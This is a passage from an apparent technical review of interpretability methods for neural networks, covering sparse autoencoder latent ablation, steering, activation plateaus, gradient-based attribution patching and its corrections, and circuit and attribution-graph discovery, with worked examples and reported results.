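error left out of both runs: F(1) − F(2) = 1.85 − 3.05 = −1.20

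Adding the error back measures the latent's effect in the network as it normally runs, which is usually what researchers want to know. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares against the reconstruction when studying single latents, and adds the error back when ablating groups of latents and measuring the model's accuracy.

The error has structure that can affect an ablation's result. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. The error may therefore contain part of the feature that a latent represents. If so, adding the error back leaves that part in the network, and the ablation underestimates the feature's importance.

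### Choosing the output

A language model outputs a vector with one logit per token, which researchers usually reduce to a single number. This number can be the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus that of another. It can also be the log-probability of one token, which depends on the logits of all the other tokens too, or the KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities before and after the edit.

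These measures can give different results for the same edit. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an edit raises only C's logit, by 2.4. The probabilities become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55. The logit difference between A and B stays the same, the log-probability of A falls by 0.69, and the KL divergence is 0.45. The logit difference gives the cleanest result when a researcher knows which two answers the model is choosing between. The KL divergence is better for finding out whether a latent does anything, but it is never negative and doesn't show which token became more likely.

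A further choice is the unit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as a positive and a negative film review. They measure the logit difference between the two answers and call its change from one prompt to the other the total effect, T. They then copy all or part of the activation from one prompt's run into the other's. Copying all of it at one position is the edit

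Δ = h_s − h_b,

where h_b is the activation in the run under study and h_s the one from the other prompt. If a researcher copies the activations at every position of a layer, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the other prompt, and the effect is exactly T. An effect of 0.5 T then has a clear meaning.

An effect larger than T is harder to interpret. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to look for directions along which patching produces the other prompt's answer. On film reviews in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single DAS direction just before the output had an effect of 3 T, so one part of the activation seemed to have a larger effect than the whole.

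A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let Δ = (1, 1), and suppose the output rises by 3 per unit of the first coordinate and falls by 2 per unit of the second. Copying both coordinates raises the output by 1, but copying only the first raises it by 3 because it leaves out the decrease from the second. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, as long as the edit is small enough for the network to be nearly linear, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. When they changed only the training objective, rewarding DAS for an effect close to T instead of a larger one, most of the excess disappeared.

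Ordinary SAEs are not trained for their latents' effects, so a latent chosen for its description is less likely to have an effect that the rest of the activation would normally offset. But ablating thousands of latents and keeping the one with the largest effect favours such latents, as training for effects would.

### Leaving the range of natural activations

Editing a latent can create activations that text never produces and that the network has not learned to process. For example, ablating an "animal" latent while a "snake" latent stays active may produce a combination that never occurs when the network reads text. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues showing that such edits can activate hidden pathways. The measured effect is then real, but it may be unrelated to how the network normally works.

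Steering carries the greatest risk because the researcher can make α as large as they like. In Lee and Heimersheim (2024), *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, the average distance between two real activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small was 81.59. Adding a vector of length 80 moves an activation about as far as replacing it with one from an unrelated token, but in a single direction.

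A large step also weakens everything else in the activation. If we add a vector of length 30 at right angles to an activation of length 10, the sum has length 31.6. The next layer rescales its input to a fixed length, which shrinks the original contents to about a third of their former share. Some of steering's effect may come from this loss rather than from the added direction. To avoid this loss, researchers can rotate the activation towards the direction without changing its length.

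### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Any test of a direction needs a comparison, and random directions turned out to be a misleading one. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the predictions much more than moving the activation equally far in a random direction. In the residual stream, the average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. This made SAE errors look systematically harmful.

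Lee and Heimersheim traced most of this to the use of a uniformly random direction as the comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a uniformly random direction moves the activation largely in ways that text rarely does. They instead used the difference between two real activations from unrelated text, or between two artificial activations drawn at random with the same means and covariances as the real ones. At equal distance, these edits were generally about as harmful as the SAE's errors. The match was almost exact in layer 6, but some differences remained in other layers.

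So the errors are no more harmful than ordinary variation of the same size. That removes the anomaly, but the errors still matter because the later layers respond to ordinary variation.

The same paper corrects an earlier experiment. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that moving an activation towards another real activation had a stronger effect than moving it towards an artificial one. They took this as a sign that real differences between activations follow the model's features. But the step from h towards another activation h′ is h′ − h, so it removes the current content as well as adding something new. Steps that included this removal had larger effects than steps that did not. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between two unrelated activations, real and artificial activations gave nearly the same results.

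### Activation plateaus

When researchers move a real activation further and further in one direction, the output often changes very little at first and then much faster. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat part an activation plateau. Lee and Heimersheim found the same pattern when they extended SAE errors beyond their actual length. A small edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction doesn't matter.

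Part of the flatness comes from the KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change and so starts out flat even if the logits change at a constant rate. With two equally likely tokens, shifting the logit difference by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, and shifting it by 0.2 gives 0.005. But plateaus also appear when researchers measure the distance between edited and unedited activations in a late layer. That distance would grow in proportion to the step if the network were linear, so the KL divergence can't be the only cause of the plateaus.

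Researchers see something similar when they move gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. According to *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, moving along most of the path can have little effect downstream, but the effect changes suddenly somewhere in the middle. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) describes regions of the residual stream where the output hardly changes. These regions appear to be much larger than those in which a network's MLPs compute an exactly linear function.

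One explanation for these plateaus is superposition. A network that computes with overlapping features has to suppress the noise they add to one another. It would also suppress small random edits, while an edit along a true feature direction would start to affect the output at a smaller size. A simpler explanation doesn't need superposition. If the model gives correct answers and these don't depend on small variations in the input, it must ignore most small changes. Both explanations predict plateaus, so observing plateaus isn't enough to tell which is right.

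Plateaus can still be used to test dictionaries, though. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) combined SAE latents into artificial activations. Matching the statistics and geometry of real combinations made these activations behave more like real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus. An activation made from plausible latents in plausible amounts is therefore missing something that affects the later layers. This could be a dependence between latents that the procedure left out, or something the SAE never captured.

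### Do SAE directions stand out?

If latents match features, steps along their decoder directions should change the output more than other steps of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim tested this in GPT-2 small, using latents that were inactive on the given text. Directions from all the SAEs had larger effects than uniformly random ones. Whether they also had larger effects than the improved baseline depended on the SAE, and directions from sparser SAEs had stronger effects.

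End-to-end SAEs did not have stronger effects than ordinary ones, even though Braun and colleagues trained them to preserve the model's output. At a similar L0, the version trained only on the output had the weakest effects of the three kinds. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that its directions are more evenly spread through activation space and so resemble uniformly random ones. Equal L0 may also be an unfair basis for comparison, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

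Later preliminary experiments compared SAE directions with contrastive ones in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. A contrastive direction is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. Here the two sets differed only in language (English or Mandarin), programming language (Python or Haskell) or gender. The researchers rotated activations in an early layer towards each direction and measured the change in the second-to-last layer.

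Perturbations along contrastive directions left the plateau after much smaller steps than the others. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, which here were differences between activations on unrelated texts. It made little difference whether the latents were strongly active on the prompt, strongly active on the opposite class, or chosen at random from the dictionary. The results also held with KL divergence as the measure, with addition in place of rotation, and in a later layer.

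This counts against the idea that the network treats each SAE direction as a special unit, but the comparison favours contrastive directions in two ways. First, the English-to-Mandarin direction probably combines many features that differ between the languages. If four perpendicular features each raise the output by 1 per unit, a step of length 1 along one of them raises it by 1, while the same length split equally among all four raises it by 2. Second, adding the direction to an English activation subtracts the English average, which removes some of the current content. Lee and Heimersheim found this kind of advantage in the earlier experiment. A fairer test would compare contrastive directions with sums of several latents and use prompts from neither class.

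### One latent in many contexts

Ablating latent i always moves the activation along the same line. But the later layers respond to the whole activation and to the other tokens, so the logits can change in a different direction in each context. Hoang and colleagues measured this variation with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active.

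For each context, the method records the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary and scales it to length 1. It then averages the cosines between all pairs of changes. If a latent promotes the same tokens in every context, the average is close to 1. If its effect is v in two contexts and −v in two others, the average is −0.33, even though all four effects lie on one line. Further tests check for such opposite effects, for a few separate clusters, and for effects that vary within a small number of dimensions. The method tries the simplest pattern first and assigns the first one that fits.

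They studied two kinds of latents. One group came from RAVEL and served to edit facts, such as the country a city belongs to. These had the following patterns:

| Result | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latents selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Latents with enough usable contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One shared direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Opposite directions or separate clusters | 12 | 11 | 3 |
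| Few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No pattern assigned | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 latents with enough contexts had one shared direction.

The other group came from tasks set up in the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, applying an invented rule or continuing a list of translations. The translation task is mixed because the prompt shows the pattern but the model has to supply the translated word. Hoang and colleagues selected latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. Of these 239 latents, counted separately for each task, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects in one shared direction and three had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The remaining 159 fitted no pattern, which makes sense for a latent that helps the model copy, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require different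 logits to rise.

A group of latents can be essential to a task even if hardly any of its members push the output in a fixed direction. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model has to give the label of a group that appears in a new list. Ablating nine selected TopK latents together lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activation frequencies and strengths left it at 93.6% on average. The selected latents lowered accuracy more than such controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the drop was as small as 4.3 percentage points in one.

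The results show that a single shared direction is rare in this model and layer, but it is less clear what most latents do instead, because more than half of those tested fitted no pattern. Scaling every change to length 1 also gives contexts where the latent has almost no effect as much weight as those where its effect is strong, so a latent with a few strong, consistent effects and many weak, erratic ones could look diffuse. Researchers who plan to steer with a latent should still measure its effect on several prompts and report the spread, since an average over opposite effects can be close to zero.

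### The same ablation in an SAE from another seed

Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, compared SAEs from different random seeds by the directions of their latents. But two latents with similar directions can be active on different inputs, so ablating them could have different effects. Li (2026) compared these effects directly in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors, with five SAEs for each of three settings.

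Li matched latents across SAEs by the cosines of their decoder directions, with one partner for each. For every pair, Li subtracted each latent's contribution from the original activations, which leaves the reconstruction error in place, and ran the remaining layers. If δ is the change in the output from ablating the first latent and δ′ the change from ablating its partner, the output error is

Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

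with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose ablation has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random, frozen decoder directions, or when Li kept the trained SAEs and shuffled the partners. Passing is therefore good evidence that two training runs found the same thing. The differences between settings are harder to explain because the layer, model and dictionary size all varied. The SAEs with the lowest share of passing pairs had by far the largest number of active latents, 552 per image patch compared with 76 in the setting with the highest share.

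Most failures arise before the later layers come into play. Li measured the same kind of error at the edited layer, using the latents' contributions in place of their effects. With decoder directions of length 1, this error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely the two latents' amounts agree across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical but ρ is 0.8, the error is already 0.4, which is too high. Even with the most favourable r, the error is 1 − c²ρ², so cρ must be at least 0.87 to reach 0.25. The usual threshold of 0.7 for a shared latent is thus too loose to ensure that two latents are interchangeable in an ablation.

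A rule based on this error correctly predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It takes much less computation than the full test because it does not run the later layers. It can still fail. For one pair, the error was 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images.

Li also tried to replace a latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. Among pairs whose encoder or decoder directions had a cosine of 0.7 or less, at most 11 latents per setting passed this way. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupy similar parts of activation space in every run. That finding is only partly reassuring, because although the other SAE may contain the same information, a fixed combination of its latents rarely reproduces the ablation.

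### Matching the size of the edits

Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if one edit is larger than the other. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) demonstrated this with recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*. They edited the model's input and observed the latents, which is the opposite direction from an ablation. Editing the input makes it possible to measure the size of the edit directly on the signal.

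Removing the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) from EEG recordings changed how often each latent was active. Over 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the mean change across latents averaged 7.33 times the change from removing an equally wide band (30 to 34 Hz). EEG signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing the alpha band also changed the recording much more. The larger effect therefore doesn't by itself show that the latents are especially sensitive to the alpha band.

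To correct for this, Cao and colleagues mixed the more strongly edited recording with the original until both edits had changed the signal by the same amount. The average ratio then fell to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations it was no longer above 1. A moderate preference for the alpha band remained, but only relative to one other band, and two of the three test sets were small, with two people in one and four in the other. On unedited recordings, the activity of the latents that responded most to the alpha band had a slightly negative average correlation with the band's share of the signal, so these latents did not simply detect the band.

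The same problem arises when researchers ablate latents in a language model. If the decoder direction has length 1, ablation moves the activation by z_i, so a latent with an amount of 10 gets an edit ten times as long as one with an amount of 1. Matching the sizes of the edits is better than dividing the effects by them, because division corrects for size only if effects grow in proportion to it, and in the tanh example they don't. The result of dividing also depends on how one measures size. For the EEG models, dividing by the change in the signal gave a ratio of 1.32, but dividing by the energy removed gave 0.28, which reverses the preference.

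## Estimating the effect from gradients

Exact ablation requires running the later layers once per latent, which soon takes too much compute. Suppose a model has 26 layers with an SAE on each, and 50 latents are active per SAE on each of 1,000 tokens. Testing them one at a time takes 1.3 million runs for a single text. Neurons require even more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

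Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation in the network, so one pass is enough to estimate the effect of every latent.

### One gradient for all latents

Let g be the gradient of F at h, the vector of slopes of the output with respect to each entry of the activation. The first-order attribution of an edit Δ is

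F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ g · Δ.

For a latent with amount z_i and decoder direction d_i, this gives

zero ablation: −z_i (g · d_i)

patching from another prompt: (z_i′ − z_i)(g · d_i).

Neel Nanda proposed this method and called it attribution patching. It takes one ordinary forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, however many latents there are. The gradient is the same for all latents at one layer and position, so each additional latent requires only a dot product.

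Kramár and colleagues rank all units by estimated effect, then patch the top ones to measure their effects exactly. False negatives are the more serious error, because a unit with a falsely low estimate never gets the exact test, while a falsely high estimate only wastes one run.

A Taylor expansion shows where the errors come from:

F(h + Δ) − F(h) = g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + R

The error of attribution patching is E = ½ ΔᵀHΔ + R, where Δ is the edit to the activation, R is a remainder, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Halving a small edit roughly halves its effect but cuts the quadratic term to a quarter. The estimate is therefore most accurate for small edits and less reliable for larger ones, such as ablating a strongly active latent.

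### Saturation

In the earlier example, F(z) = 4·tanh(z/2) at z = 3, the slope is 0.36. The gradient gives these estimates:

| Edit | Estimated effect | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | −1.08 | −3.62 |
| Mean ablation | −0.72 | −1.77 |
| Steering by +3 | +1.08 | +0.36 |

The estimate for zero ablation is less than a third of the true effect because it uses the slope at z = 3, where the curve is flat, while the ablation crosses the steep part. This problem, called saturation, gets worse as the latent becomes stronger. At z = 10, the estimated effect of ablation is −0.004 and the true effect is −4.00, so ranking latents by the gradient estimate would put a latent that accounts for the entire output near the bottom.

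A gradient from halfway along the edit does much better. The slope at z = 1.5 is 1.19, which gives −3.58. Integrated gradients extend this idea to the whole path from h to h + Δ:

F(h + Δ) − F(h) = Δ · ∫₀¹ ∇F(h + tΔ) dt

The dot product of Δ with the gradient at each point is the rate at which F changes along the path, so integrating it gives exactly the total change, here −3.62. In practice, researchers average the gradient over a limited number of points. Using five evenly spaced points gives −3.63.

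The equality holds only if the path changes nothing but the latent in question, so each latent needs its own series of gradients. That removes the main advantage of attribution patching. A cheaper variant moves all the units along their paths together and uses the same gradients for all of them, but it measures something else. Take the earlier example of two latents that do the same job, with z_1 = z_2 = 3 and output 4·tanh((z_1 + z_2)/2). There are now three different scores for latent 1:

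gradient at the starting point: −0.06

integrated gradients along its own path: −0.36

integrated gradients with both latents moving together: −1.99

The second is the exact effect of ablating latent 1 alone. The third is half the effect of ablating both. The third is wrong as an estimate of a single ablation, but more useful for finding latents that can substitute for each other.

### Attention and cancellation

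Attention is a common source of saturation. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, a scaled and shifted tanh. A head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token is on the flat part of this curve, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing the key is close to zero.

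Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing exactly the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce, then using the gradient only from there onward. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

The second correction deals with cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 11%, the two parts cancel and the estimate is about zero. GradDrop computes one estimate for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values. Blocking a layer on the indirect path keeps the two parts from cancelling. This requires one additional backward pass per layer.

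The combination is called AtP*. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the most influential neurons and attention vectors with less computation than any method that did not use gradients, and AtP* missed fewer of them. For attention, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Of the three neurons where GradDrop helped most, two had a direct effect more than five times their total effect, as the explanation requires, but the third had no direct effect at all. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop.

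### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient itself. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the formula g · Δ but uses coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The rules aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer. Several of them treat part of a nonlinear function as a constant:

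- Attention weights stay at their current values.
- The factor by which a layer rescales the residual stream stays at its current value.
- An activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, keeps that factor.

In the tanh example, the last rule writes F(z) as z times F(z)/z and holds the second factor at its current value, 3.62/3 = 1.21. Its estimate for zero ablation is −3 × 1.21 = −3.62, which is exact because the edit removes the whole input and F(0) = 0. For mean ablation, the rule gives −2.41, while the true effect is −1.77. For steering by +3, it gives +3.62, while the true effect is +0.36, and this estimate is worse than the gradient's. The rule replaces the slope at one point with the average slope from zero to the current value, so it helps only if the edit covers roughly the same range.

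Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on indirect object identification, where the model has to continue a sentence such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to" with the right name. They used eight models and 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, and those from relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. However, these results come from large edits that replace the entire output of an MLP, and from a single task with a fixed template.

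### Adding the quadratic term

The Taylor expansion suggests a more direct correction, which is to compute the first part of the error and add it to the estimate. For an activation with n entries, the Hessian has n² entries, too many to compute. But the correction needs only the product HΔ, which is the gradient of the single number g · Δ, so one more backward pass is enough. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use

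estimate = g · Δ + ½ Δ · (HΔ).

For zero ablation in the tanh example, the quadratic term is −1.47, which brings the estimate from −1.08 to −2.56. For steering by +3, the quadratic term is also −1.47, which changes the estimate from +1.08 to −0.39 and gives it the wrong sign. This happens because the quadratic approximation has a peak that the real curve lacks, and a large step goes past it.

Zhang and Wang's remedy is to divide the edit into K equal steps and apply the corrected formula at each. Their bound on the remaining error falls with the square of K. Two steps are enough to bring the zero ablation to −3.55. The table shows results for attention heads in language models. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

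| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, as in the steering example. Five steps and integrated gradients perform about equally well with the same number of backward passes. On the 8-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

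The errors of around 40% on factual recall are harder to explain. Integrated gradients are exact with enough points, so the error should shrink as researchers add more. On Pythia-410M it didn't shrink, and it was still above 18% with 35 points or more. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or something other than curvature contributes to the measured error.

Zhang and Wang also used the quadratic term to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score is

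|ΔᵀHΔ| / (2 |g · Δ|),

the size of the correction relative to the estimate. In the tanh example it is 1.36, far above their recommended cut-off of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this cut-off flagged 40% of the units and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged units had errors that large. One attention head in GPT-2 shows what the correction can do. It had the seventh-largest true effect and attribution patching ranked it 27th, underestimating its effect by a factor of 4.4. The score flagged it, and a single correction moved it up to 12th.

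A correction that takes less compute would use only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature barely correlated (0.04) with the curvature of the output, and correcting with it gave errors above 750%. Most of the error comes from how the later layers respond, so it is hard to guess from a unit's own activation whether its estimate is reliable.

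### Spending a few exact measurements

Another approach is to run some exact patches and learn from the errors they reveal in the gradient estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many units' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. A curve like tanh would produce this pattern. It bends downwards at z = 3, so the true effect is below the estimate for both ablation and steering, even though ablation has a negative effect and steering a positive one.

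Their method, Guided-AP, works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every unit from one gradient and divide the units into eight groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Measure a few units from each group exactly and take the median error.
3. Spend the remaining exact measurements on the units with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all units that remain unmeasured.

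When Zhang and colleagues took 256 exact measurements per layer on MLP neurons of Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17–26% lower on three tasks than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, it was 14–18% lower. The small sample has to represent ordinary units. When they used the median error of the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

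Zhang and colleagues tried a correction for each attention head over many prompts of one task, learned from the estimate's errors on earlier prompts. The correction reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75–79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B. Using it on a new task is therefore risky unless researchers set aside some exact measurements to test it. Zhang and colleagues leave sparse features to future work.

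### How good are the estimates for SAE latents?

Most of these tests concern neurons, heads and whole layers. Zhang and Wang also ran one on SAE latents in GPT-2 small, using 50 prompts for indirect object identification and about 2,500 latents in each of two layers. Uncorrected attribution patching had correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 with exact patching. The quadratic term reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the error was already very small.

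The likely reason is that a single latent usually makes up a small part of an activation, so patching it is a small edit, and a first-order Taylor expansion is most accurate for small edits. The result also agrees with the finite-difference check by Farnik and colleagues, where slopes between latents predicted the effect of larger changes across one MLP. The result is good evidence that first-order attribution can work for single latents, but it comes from one small model and one task, and a high correlation over thousands of latents can hide large relative errors in a few of them. The estimate is more doubtful for latents that are unusually active, for groups of latents ablated together, and for steering at high strength.

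Gradient estimates can be much more reliable in one model than in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the attention output in each layer of the module that generates the movements. The correlation between the gradient estimates and exact patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 and not statistically significant in π0.5.

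Changes of direction produced the worst failures in π0.5. In four layers, the gradient estimate was close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching gave a clearly negative effect. Excluding these changes raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they explain only part of the discrepancy. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear responses accumulate over the layers. The size of the patched unit cannot be the only factor, since both models received the same kinds of edit. Accurate estimates in one network therefore do not guarantee accurate estimates in another, and the obvious safeguard is to check them against exact patching on a sample of units.

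### Sparse feature circuits

Researchers mainly use these estimates to find circuits, the small parts of a network's computation that are responsible for particular behaviours. A circuit's units can be attention heads, neurons or SAE latents. Circuits made of SAE latents are called sparse feature circuits, and the method for finding them is due to Marks and colleagues. The search needs gradients because SAEs on every layer give tens of thousands of candidates, too many to test one by one.

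In outline, the procedure has these steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and pairs of prompts that differ in the relevant respect. For subject–verb agreement, one prompt has a singular subject and the other a plural one, and the output is the logit difference between the two verb forms.
2. Write each activation as a sum of SAE latents plus the reconstruction error, which stays in the computation.
3. Estimate the effect of each latent from gradients. According to Jafari and colleagues, Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients here for greater accuracy.
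4. Keep the latents whose estimated effects are largest, and estimate in the same way how strongly they influence one another.
5. Rerun the model with exact interventions to check the selection.

The last step protects against errors in the third. Researchers can ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears, or ablate everything else and see whether it remains. A common measure for the second test is

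faithfulness = (output with the circuit alone − output with everything ablated) / (output of the full model − output with everything ablated).

If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 3 with the circuit alone and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit can have high faithfulness and still include unnecessary latents, or leave out ones that duplicate the effects of others.

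Jafari and colleagues used relevance patching for the third step when studying subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients and took less computation to find.

Two methods can find circuits that are similarly faithful but different. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied relevance patching and the version of integrated gradients that moves all units together to six tasks in five models. When the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits from the two methods for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits from integrated gradients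 for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

Li and Subramani also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. With integrated gradients and the same large units, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Preliminary results suggest that circuits of learned features aren't both consistent and specific either. This is a problem for describing how a model performs a task in general, but less so for explaining a single output.

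### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, and its edges estimate how much each latent contributes to later ones. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs by replacing each MLP with a transcoder. The basic construction is

1. Run the prompt and record which transcoder latents are active and their amounts.
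2. For each active latent j, compute the slope of its pre-activation with respect to the amount of every earlier active latent i.
3. Multiply the slope by the amount of latent i to get the weight of the edge from i to j.
4. Trace the strongest edges back from the output token to the words of the prompt.
5. Ablate or steer some of the latents in the original model and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

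The direct contribution of one transcoder latent to another is the product given earlier. If we also hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their current values, the paths through attention become linear too, so every edge is an exact contribution within the replacement model. The gradient estimate can still be wrong about the original model, because the replacement leaves out the mismatch between transcoders and MLPs and any change in attention. The fifth step is essential because no other step tests the original model. Agreement in that step supports only the edges that researchers tested, on that prompt.

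### Latents that enter or leave

A graph built only from active latents also can't predict that an inactive one will switch on. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters between TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers. Let J be the Jacobian of the layer between them. Increasing latent i by one unit changes the pre-activation of latent j in the next SAE by approximately

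e_j · (J d_i).

The standard graph adds these changes to the latents that were active before the edit and leaves all others at zero. But a TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations, so a small change can alter the selection. Take k = 2 and pre-activations of 5, 3 and 2.9, and suppose an ablation changes them to 5, 2.8 and 3:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount before | 5 | 3 | 0 |
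| True amount after | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Standard graph | 5 | 2.8 | 0 |

The graph predicts the changes in the pre-activations perfectly but misses nearly all of the change in the amounts. Li's solution, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all pre-activations and then selects the k largest again. It is named after a latent's margin, the distance its pre-activation must move before the selection changes.

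On five public pairs of SAEs for Pythia models, ablating one latent changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the total squared change. Li measured error as the length of the difference between the predicted and true change, divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. On one pair for Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. With ReLU SAEs, where a latent's activation rises gradually from zero, the standard graph's error was 0.075. Most of its error with TopK SAEs therefore comes from the TopK rule. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs also have thresholds at which activations jump, but Li did not measure them.

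Better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li inserted both graphs' predicted amounts into Pythia-70M and measured the change in the logit difference on subject–verb agreement. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

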